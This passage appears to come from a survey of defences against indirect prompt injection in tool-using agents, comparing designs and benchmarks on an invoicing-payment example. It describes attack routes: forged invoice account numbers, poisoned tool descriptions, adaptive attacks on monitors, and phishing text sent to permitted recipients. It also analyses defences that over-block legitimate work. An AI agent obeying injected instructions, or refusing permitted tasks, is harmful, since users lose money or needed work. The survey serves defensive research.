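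CapLite makes agents much less useful. Agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of attacked tasks, compared with 50.2% for agents with no defence. The bigger problem is that a small model has to plan all its writes in advance. In 43% of the failed benign runs, the plan contained the wrong writes or missed one that the task needed. The check on values accounts for less of the loss. When Xu and colleagues removed it on eight of the models, the share of tasks completed without an attack rose only from 25.6% to 31.2%, still far below the undefended 47.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

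Allowing the model to add writes after reading raised completed tasks by only about two points, to 27.7%, and let 53 attacks through. An attacker could then add a call whose values all happened to appear in the user's request.

### How far the rules carry over

Xu and colleagues developed the rules on one AgentDojo suite, Workspace, and applied them to the other three. To check the rules' output, they had a language model label every tool as read or write, and every argument of a write tool as authority or free text, without showing it that output.

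| Suite | Tools classified the same way | Arguments classified the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace (development) | 24 of 24 | 20 of 27 |
| Slack | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Banking | 11 of 11 | 13 of 20 |
| Travel | 28 of 28 | 13 of 21 |

The rules did about as well on the three held-out suites as on Workspace, the suite used to develop them. They matched the labeller on all 50 new tools and on 37 of the 52 new arguments (71%, compared with 74% on Workspace). There is no sign that the rules were overfitted to Workspace.

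Across all four suites, the rules and the labeller agreed on only 57 of 79 arguments, but most of the 22 disagreements are not especially worrying. In five, the rules were stricter, for example in treating the name of a new file as an authority field. In the other 17, the labeller classed an argument as authority and the rules classed it as a time or a control. CapLite still restricts controls, such as a sharing permission, to what the request states. It doesn't restrict times, so an injection could change the date of a transaction or reservation. The rules never classed an authority field as free text, which would have been the most dangerous error.

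All four suites come from the same developers, though, who tend to start a tool's name with a plain English verb. Other developers may choose a vague name such as `execute`, or use another language. The argument labels also came from a language model, and Xu and colleagues report checking only the tool classes by hand.

### The rules on an invoicing connector

The published rules handle the four invoicing tools well without any manual annotation, assuming that the tools' descriptions start with the same verbs as their names. The rules classify `list_invoices` and `get_invoice` as read-only, and `update_supplier` and `pay_invoice` as write tools. They treat the invoice number, amount and account of a payment as authority fields.

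Suppose the invoicing company then adds `refund_invoice`, with the description "Refund a paid invoice to the customer." The verb "refund" is on neither list, so CapLite refuses to run the tool. The lists also lack "settle", "approve" and "void", which an invoicing service might well use. Refusing is the right way to fail, since the user loses a function but no money. If the description said "Make a refund to the customer", CapLite would accept the tool as a write tool, because "make" is an effect verb.

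A listed verb can cause more trouble than an unlisted one. The reading verbs include "return", presumably because so many descriptions start with "Returns the list of...". Under the published rules, a tool that an honest developer named `return_payment` and described as "Return a payment to the customer" would be read-only. The agent could then call it while looking things up, without having committed to it and without any check on the account, because CapLite checks web addresses in read-only calls but not account numbers.

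The request to pay everything due this week states no invoice number, amount or account, so CapLite would have to ask the user about each value. The model also has to commit to its payments before it has the number of invoices, and a plan of this kind can't contain a loop. CapLite works much better if the user types those values into the request, but that leaves the user doing most of the work.

The same rule applies to a recipient named only in an e-mail. If the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the new address in Dana's last e-mail, the address isn't in the request, so CapLite asks for confirmation. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task. In one example, an agent needed a Slack channel whose name appeared only in a tool result, and it finished the task after a single confirmation from a simulated user. Confirmation requests were the main cause of 84 of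 the 1,046 failed benign runs, and the undefended agent completed the same task in 41 of those 84. A real user would also have to notice if an address looked like Dana's but wasn't hers.

Xu and colleagues tried a looser rule, which accepted a record found during the task if its description matched a phrase in the request. The rule made little difference to the number of tasks completed. An attacker who planted a matching record succeeded in 23 of 103 runs, because a record's description doesn't show who created it.

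### A model that answers narrower questions

The remaining designs use a model to interpret the tool or the call, but leave the final decision to code. They differ mainly in when the model runs and whether its input includes untrusted text.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five multiple-choice questions about every proposed call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
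- Is the request clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the request justify the values in the call?

A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a decision, and the call is refused if no rule matches. Because the questions don't mention any particular tool, a new connector needs no policy entry.

MetaPermit draws its questions from AgentDojo's tasks and uses the same questions and rules on AgentDyn. Security carried over, with no injection leading to a harmful call on either of the two main models across both benchmarks and five fixed attacks. Agents did lose more of their usefulness on AgentDyn. With MiniMax-M2.7, they completed 69.4% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, close to the 72.0% they completed undefended. On AgentDyn's three suites, they completed between 17% and 36%, against 31% to 55% undefended. With Qwen3-235B, the AgentDyn range was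 9% to 19%, against 45% to 69%. The unfamiliar tools may not be the cause, because AgentDyn's tasks are also longer and more often require following instructions from third parties.

The answers are also unstable. When Ma and colleagues ran 50 calls through MetaPermit 20 times each, it gave the same five answers every time for only 6% of them. The rules reduce this variation somewhat, but the final decision was the same in all 20 runs for only 42% of the calls, so a user could get a different decision on the other 58% by trying again. A model that simply answers "allow" or "deny" gave the same decision every time for 32% of the calls.

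The model that answers the questions reads earlier tool results, so an injection in those results could influence it. Ma and colleagues gave it 95 harmful calls with an injection that revealed MetaPermit's rules and told the model which answers to give. The injection made the action seem less risky in 16.8% of calls, but MetaPermit allowed none of the calls. It seems hard to persuade a model that a payment to a stranger matches a request that doesn't mention one. A false account number on a genuine invoice would be a harder case, because the user asked the assistant to pay it.

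PACT, described in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), bases its policy on the tool rather than the individual call. It gives each of the tool's arguments a role, such as target, command, credential or content. A web page may supply the content of an e-mail but not its target. Like CapLite, PACT assigns the clear cases by rule, so recipients and accounts become targets. It also tracks where each value came from, using a model to work out the origin when simpler matching fails.

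Fan and colleagues measured how well this works on 20 real MCP tools, which is rare in this literature. PACT assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. If 87.1% is a per-argument rate and errors are independent, PACT would get the roles of all three `pay_invoice` arguments right about two times in three (0.871³). It treats ambiguous fields cautiously, so many of its errors probably block legitimate calls. Some argument names are ambiguous even to a careful reader. For example, `query` can be harmless text in one tool and a database command in another.

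On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models tested and completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks, which is 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. The security improvement is small, because the undefended agents already scored between 88.9% and 96.3%, which would correspond to only one to three successful attacks among the 27 injection tasks. For two weaker models, the paper gives security as 96.3% in the text but 100% in the results table.

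### Who may supply the account number

ROPE and ToolFence both use a model to classify the tools in advance and a model to read the user's request at the start of each task. They differ in when they let an outside document, such as an invoice, supply a sensitive value.

For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 read the tool descriptions once and listed every sensitive argument, with a default rule for where its value may come from. The researchers reviewed the list and then kept it fixed. For each task, a model called the router reads the request and can adjust the defaults, but it never sees tool results. If a rule m accepts a set of sources A(m), the values it admits at step t are

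Adm_t(m) = { v : v occurs whole in some text c ∈ C_t(a), with a ∈ A(m) }

where C_t(a) is everything the agent has read so far from source a. There are three possible sources: the request itself, a sender whom the request names and the platform has authenticated, and the user's own protected records. An attacker can't get a value into any of these by rewording an e-mail.

This would suit the invoicing connector if the firm's supplier records counted as protected. With ROPE, the assistant could then pay a supplier whose account is on file. But the records must stay trustworthy while the assistant works, and `update_supplier` can change them. Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE's records stay safe if every tool that writes to a protected field checks the new value at least as strictly as any tool that later relies on it. The firm would break this condition if it let the assistant copy account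 numbers from e-mails into its supplier records.

On AgentDyn, attack success with ROPE was only 0.2% to 0.3% on four agent models, and adaptive attacks hardly changed it. Without attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% undefended, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. However, ROPE relied on Opus, a much stronger model than the agent, to interpret requests. When Gemini-3-Flash interpreted them instead, attack success rose to 5.8%, because Gemini loosened 67 default rules over 60 tasks, while Opus had loosened two.

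ROPE can ignore any adjustment that loosens a default. With this restriction, no attacks succeeded with any router, but the cheaper routers completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks. The defaults without a router completed 25.0%, also with no successful attacks. A firm that can't afford a strong router might therefore do better using only the defaults.

In one task that failed under ROPE, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it, following the instructions on the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. It would block the payment even if the request named the bill's file, because anyone might have written the text inside. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call, 83 were of this general type.

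ToolFence instead has its model turn the request into specific permissions, each with a tool, a limit on the number of uses, and a required source for every sensitive value. If the user asks the agent to pay a named bill, ToolFence allows the recipient and amount stated in that bill, and blocks an account number that comes from anywhere else. The agent would pay the electricity bill, but it would also pay a forged one if the attacker could write the file that the user named.

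ToolFence relies on the user's judgement about which document to use, which is reasonable for a file that the firm created and risky for an attachment from a stranger. ROPE doesn't, so it can't pay a new supplier until someone has put the account on record. For payments, ROPE's restriction seems the better default, since most firms would want a person to check a new supplier's account anyway.

ToolFence can also add permissions during a task, after a separate model reviews the request. On Agent Security Bench with Llama-3.3-70B, removing this feature lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. Removing the checks on where values come from raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0% and lowered benign utility by two points. It did worst on attacks spread over many steps, which succeeded 29.4%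 of the time. Li and colleagues attribute some of these successes to the reviewing model granting overly broad permissions.

### Returning only the fields the agent needs

Another approach restricts what the agent reads instead of setting a policy on its calls. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) prompt the agent's model before each call to specify the data it expects, including the format and limits. When the result arrives, the model extracts only that data. For example, an agent that needs an e-mail address receives the address but not the comment field beside it.

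This design needs no prior knowledge of the tool, so it is the easiest of these designs to extend to a new connector. When an agent needs a long text, such as a whole e-mail, a second step shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call. With both steps, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was below 1% for three open models.

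The tests used fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker would target the model that extracts the data, because that model has to read the injection. Legitimate invoices could also wrongly trigger the second step, because an invoice is a request for payment and might well prompt a call to `pay_invoice`. A false account number with the right number of digits would pass through the first step unchanged.

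The designs would therefore treat the same payment quite differently:

| Design | What a new tool needs | An account number found only on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| CapLite | Verbs and argument names that fit the rules | Asks the user |
| MetaPermit | A truthful description | Depends on whether the model thinks the request justifies it |
| PACT | A role for each argument | Blocks it, unless a trusted procedure certifies the value |
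| ROPE | A reviewed list of sensitive arguments, and reliable data on who wrote what | Blocks it |
| ToolFence | A reviewed classification of the tool and its arguments | Allows it if the user named the invoice as the source |
| Result parsing | Nothing | Passes it on if the format is right |

### Limits of schema-derived policies

Free text is a problem for every design that checks arguments. The body of an e-mail can legitimately contain almost anything, so rules about origins can't restrict it much. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in its tests with fixed attacks, 21 put harmful content into a message to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. CapLite leaves message text unrestricted too, and Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee. On the invoicing connector, a note to the right supplier could still contain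 a false claim or confidential figures.

Misleading names can cause CapLite to make mistakes even when nobody intended to deceive, as `return_payment` does. An argument called `message` might carry a command to another system, but CapLite would treat it as free text. A model that reads the whole description should handle such cases better, and ToolFence's instructions tell the model not to infer risk from parts of names. But a model can also misread a description, and it is harder to predict when. Fixed rules make the same mistake every time, so a developer can run them over a new connector's schemas and check the results before anyone uses the connector.

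The most serious limit is that the server supplies the schema. A dishonest server could describe a payment tool as a lookup, and a rule or model that relied on the schema would have no evidence against it. Like CapLite, MetaPermit and ROPE assume that tool descriptions are honest. The proxy in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* classifies MCP tools from metadata that an untrusted server may have written. It sends uncertain cases to the user, but a well-written false description may not produce an uncertain classification.

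ToolFence comes closest to dealing with this. It keeps the descriptions that the agent reads separate from a reviewed copy of the schemas, and only the reviewed copy can affect permissions. On 150 tool-poisoning cases from MCPTox, this lowered the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 38.1% to 6.1%. Those results depend on the reviewed copy, which a firm installing a stranger's invoicing connector doesn't have until somebody checks what the tools do, ideally by running `pay_invoice` and `update_supplier` on a test account as well as reading their descriptions.

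## Open-ended tasks and over-blocking

When an agent gains a new connector, a defence has to keep the agent safe and still let it use the connector. Tests of prompt injection defences have mostly measured safety better than over-blocking. In open-ended tasks, the agent finds out what to do next from what it reads, and agents completed almost none of these tasks under several defences with excellent security records.

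### Zero attacks, zero payments

Suppose ten invoices are due this week and one is fraudulent. A policy that refuses every call to `pay_invoice` has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also leaves the nine legitimate invoices unpaid. An assistant that crashes whenever it opens an invoice would have the same results.

Benign utility reveals over-blocking only if the test includes tasks that need the blocked action. If all the user tasks involve reading invoices and all the attacks involve payments, a policy that refuses every payment gets perfect scores for both security and utility. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which tests ways of evolving the safety software around an agent, adds a check called validator utility, which gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection. If the agent can't pay a supplier even when its user asks, its low attack success rate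 partly reflects the loss of that ability.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn to measure whether defended agents can still do realistic work. It has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task runs with every attacker goal in its suite, which gives 20 × 9 + 20 × 9 + 20 × 10 = 560 attack cases. The agent has about 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. A task takes 7.1 steps on average.

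The formats are also more realistic. Web pages are HTML instead of plain text, and an attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertising banner. The environment also responds to the agent's actions. For example, if the agent requests an invoice through a web form, an e-mail arrives with the invoice attached.

Every task includes at least one third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a bank transfer above $500 needs a one-time code from the user's inbox, and a rejected GitHub push comes with advice to pull first. An agent will therefore fail these tasks if its defence makes it ignore all instructions in tool results.

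AgentDojo rarely tests this. Most of its tasks resemble "Pay the bill bill-december-2023.txt", where an agent can plan both calls (read the file, then send the money) before it reads anything. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defence for agents that replan, counts 20 data-dependent tasks, presumably using a looser definition. By the stricter count, a defence that failed all six tasks would lose only about six percentage points of benign utility.

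The table gives AgentDyn results for GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
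| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Every defence that kept attack success below 5% also lost at least 40% of the agent's benign utility.

### Why the detectors failed

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of ProtectAI and PIGuard to their inability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Ordinary false alarms may also explain much of the failure. Liu calculated that ProtectAI and PIGuard would stop 69.1% and 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, respectively, by flagging tool results that contained no instructions. At their false positive rate of about 30%, a task with seven clean tool results has about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of getting through, if errors are independent.

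Raising a detector's threshold may not reduce false positives enough. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on legitimate text that contains security vocabulary. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above brought the false positive rate below 10% on such text from outside sources, whatever the detector's architecture. The strongest detector assigned near-certain scores to many of its mistakes. Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false positives on the benchmark's own curated texts, but most of those on outside texts remained.

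Detectors don't have to over-block this much. Liu calculates that the Horizon-Labs detector would stop none of AgentDojo's tasks and Wolf Defender would stop 3.1%. Li and colleagues didn't test either detector on AgentDyn, where legitimate results more often contain instructions.

Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, rarely raises false alarms, but when it finds an injection, the application discards the whole tool result, including information the user's task needs. An application could remove only the flagged sentences, as Ma and colleagues did in AutoDojo, their benchmark of adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, utility under attack was 37.3% with this method, compared with 13.7% in Li and colleagues' tests, but attack success was also higher, at 45.9% compared with 28.5%. Splitting the text also changes what the detector scores, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect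 of discarding less.

### Why the structural defences failed

Tool Filter has a model choose the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. On AgentDyn it often removed tools that became necessary only later. For instance, a user who asks the agent to pay a bill doesn't mention the e-mail tool that the agent needs to fetch the bank's one-time code.

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any results, and it completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Missing policies may have contributed. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each suite, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. But it also did badly where policies were available. *Trident* includes ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks that reuses AgentDojo's tools, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. With the policies its developers wrote for those tools, CaMeL completed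 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fixed program therefore seems to be the main problem.

Progent updates its policy as it works, but Li and colleagues found that its errors in assigning permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better because its validator can approve some departures from the initial plan, but it still blocked many steps that were not in the plan.

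Meta-SecAlign does not rely on a plan that an open-ended task could break, which helps explain its much higher utility. Its attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn, where the undefended Llama model's rate was 11.9%. The training may have helped more than this comparison suggests, because the undefended model completed only 10% of the tasks and so probably often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions too. Dhouib and colleagues found that the same training recipe held Gemma-4-12B's attack success rate to 1.0% on AgentDyn but cut its benign utility by 16 points. Open-ended tasks can therefore expose a loss of either safety or usefulness, depending on the model.

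### Objections to AgentDyn

AgentDyn's main results come from older models, which Li and colleagues chose because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. An appendix reports results for some newer models. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. It completed 28.3% of tasks with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent, 13.3% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI or CaMeL. The defences still over-blocked with this better model, even though there were very few attacks left to stop.

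That low attack rate is for a single fixed template. When Li and colleagues designed attacks by hand for AgentDyn's scenarios, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. This weakness affects the security results but not benign utility, which is measured without attacks.

AgentDyn also changes task length, the number of tools and the data format, so replanning may not explain every failure. Undefended GPT-4o completed every task that took two steps but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten. Difficulty alone still can't explain the defences' losses, because undefended GPT-4o completed about half its tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With only 60 tasks, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. DRIFT's 30% is 18 tasks, consistent with a true rate between about 20% and 43%.

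A more serious limitation is that every AgentDyn task was designed to require replanning, so the benchmark is a good test of that ability but a poor estimate of how often a defence would fail in ordinary use. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL completed 46.4% of AgentDojo's tasks and 8.9% of ReplanInject's. A firm's results would be closer to the first figure if its assistant mostly pays named bills, and closer to the second if it handles a general inbox. Neither benchmark measures how common each kind of request is.

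Li and colleagues also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped at steps such as one-time codes. This makes scores comparable but removes an option that a real assistant would have. The option matters a lot for FIDES, which tracks where data came from. On ReplanInject under attack, FIDES completed 5.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 3.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it could ask for approval and the user always agreed, it completed 36.6% and 75.2%.

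Those approvals also let 6.5% and 6.0% of attacks through. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. A careful user can therefore safely recover much of the lost usefulness, but has to answer more than one question per task.

### AutoDojo

AutoDojo addresses the objection about fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and had another model revise each injection over six rounds. The table gives the GPT-4o-mini results for some of the defences. DataFilter is a model that deletes injected instructions from tool results.

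| Defence | Attack success on AgentDojo, fixed | Attack success on AgentDojo, adaptive | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
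| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | Not tested |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 43.3% |

On AgentDojo, Progent resists adaptive attacks and loses only 3.5 points of benign utility, but on AgentDyn it loses 40 points. ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from but doesn't fix the plan in advance, kept most of its utility on both benchmarks.

Progent's 7.7% attack success rate may also be too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model to write its policies, then tested them on the version that used GPT-4o. They describe the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by targeting the GPT-4o version directly. The choice of agent model matters at least as much as the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack success rate never exceeded 1.8%, even with no defence.

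### How precisely the user specifies the task

Ma and colleagues divide user requests into three types. A fully specified request includes the action and all its details, such as "Pay £800 to account 1234 for invoice 77." A parameter-open request includes the action but leaves some details to outside content, such as "Pay invoice 77." An action-open request leaves even the action to outside content, such as "Do what the supplier's e-mail asks."

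Adaptive attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in AgentDojo succeeded more often when the request was more open-ended. PIGuard lowered the success rates, but they were still higher for more open-ended requests.

| Type of request | No defence | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| Parameter-open | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Action-open | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

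Action-open requests, such as telling the assistant to do whatever an e-mail asks, are the hardest for any defence that relies on the user's stated intent. When a request is fully specified, code can compare the proposed payment with the user's words. When it is parameter-open, code can still check that the user wanted a payment, but it needs another source for the account. When it is action-open, an honest request in the e-mail and an injected one both match the user's instruction, and *Trident* concludes that no policy can always tell them apart. Detectors have a similar problem, because an attack no longer needs to look like an attempt to override the user.

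Progent's rate for action-open requests is low partly because it often keeps the assistant from acting. Ma and colleagues found that when a request doesn't name an action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data. This prevents the assistant from making a payment the user wanted, as well as one an attacker requested.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. The three AgentDojo suites tested have only four action-open tasks, which give 24 attack cases. PIGuard's 54.2% is therefore 13 successful attacks. The pattern also appears in AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub suites, but not in its daily life suite, where more than 66% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent for every type of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent follows similar steps in that suite whatever the request, so it encounters injections equally often.

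The categories are uncertain. AutoDojo classes 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as action-open, while the ROPE study by Ma and colleagues counts eight using the same three categories. The ROPE study found three of those eight that no agent model completed, so poor performance on action-open tasks isn't always caused by the defence.

A request can leave the action open but still name a source that the platform can verify. In one of the ROPE study's examples, a user asked the agent to follow John's e-mailed instructions for updating a GitHub repository. DRIFT refused the first step because it wasn't in the original plan. ROPE completed the task because the user had named John and the e-mail system could confirm he sent the message. This check doesn't assess whether the request is sensible, only who sent it, so it wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over John's account.

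### Newer defences that allow replanning

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents in changing environments have to revise their plans. A plan with branches can cover a few expected problems, but nobody can list every error a task might produce. The agent's permissions may have to change too, and each change gives an injection another chance to influence them.

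On ReplanInject, attacks against Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, when the user approved every policy update. That is the default in Progent's own evaluation. Progent's resistance to AutoDojo therefore doesn't show that it is safe when a task requires its policy to change.

Some newer defences do much better on AgentDyn than the ones Li and colleagues tested. One of them, Dhouib and colleagues' RAISED, preserved almost all of Gemma's benign utility. *SecPO* (2026) reports that its adversarially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of the 60 tasks, as many as the undefended model. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some shoes and, if it was below 4.0, buy a different pair for under $100. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better pair for $80.49. Because the user had already set the conditions, the agent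 needed to find new facts more than it needed to follow new instructions.

On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded against *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that applies explicit rules, and the agent completed 48.3% of the tasks. This result and RAISED's both come from tests with fixed attacks. The *AgentWatcher* paper acknowledges that some loss of utility is hard to avoid, because benign instructions can be inherently hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

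*Trident* combines replanning with a structural defence. As in the dual-model pattern, the planner never reads untrusted text, and a second model answers the planner's questions about that text in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A third model writes the task's policy from the user's request, the tool definitions and an administrator's rules. Ordinary code checks every output from all three models.

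The code also limits how much untrusted content can influence the plan. Each answer uses up part of a budget, β, according to how many bits of information it can carry. A second budget, σ, covers signals such as failed calls. If the models' randomness and the user's decisions are held fixed, an attacker can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of actions visible to the monitor. For example, three yes-or-no answers about an invoice use three bits, so with no other signals an attacker can choose among at most eight sequences. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

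The limit was very loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 bits of the second, depending on the model, and 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences. The budgets in the main tests were also too large to stop anything, so the protection came from hiding untrusted text, enforcing the policy and asking the user.

Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks in the ReplanInject benchmark under attack, compared with 34% to 69% for Progent and less than 10% for CaMeL. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2%, compared with 64.4% for Trident. Trident prompted the user for approval about once per run. If the user approved everything, between 3.4% and 4.8% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, and the strongest adaptive attack had a 10.0% success rate. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's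 call. The results may favour Trident somewhat, since the same researchers designed both the defence and the benchmark.

One of *Trident*'s examples closely resembles the invoicing connector. A user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's e-mail that includes an invoice. The administrator's rules allow a payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file, and the account number comes from the supplier's record, not the e-mail, so an injection can't introduce a new account. It could still affect which supplier on file gets paid, and the amount up to the cap, because there is no trusted record of what the firm owes. The user can lower that cap by adding "at most $2,500" to the request.

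Trident costs about 12 cents per AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1, compared with about 1 cent for an undefended agent. Its tests reused AgentDojo's tools, so they don't show how well its policy-writing model would handle unfamiliar ones. Before the assistant could use `pay_invoice`, an administrator would have to set a payment cap and specify which supplier records it may take account numbers from.
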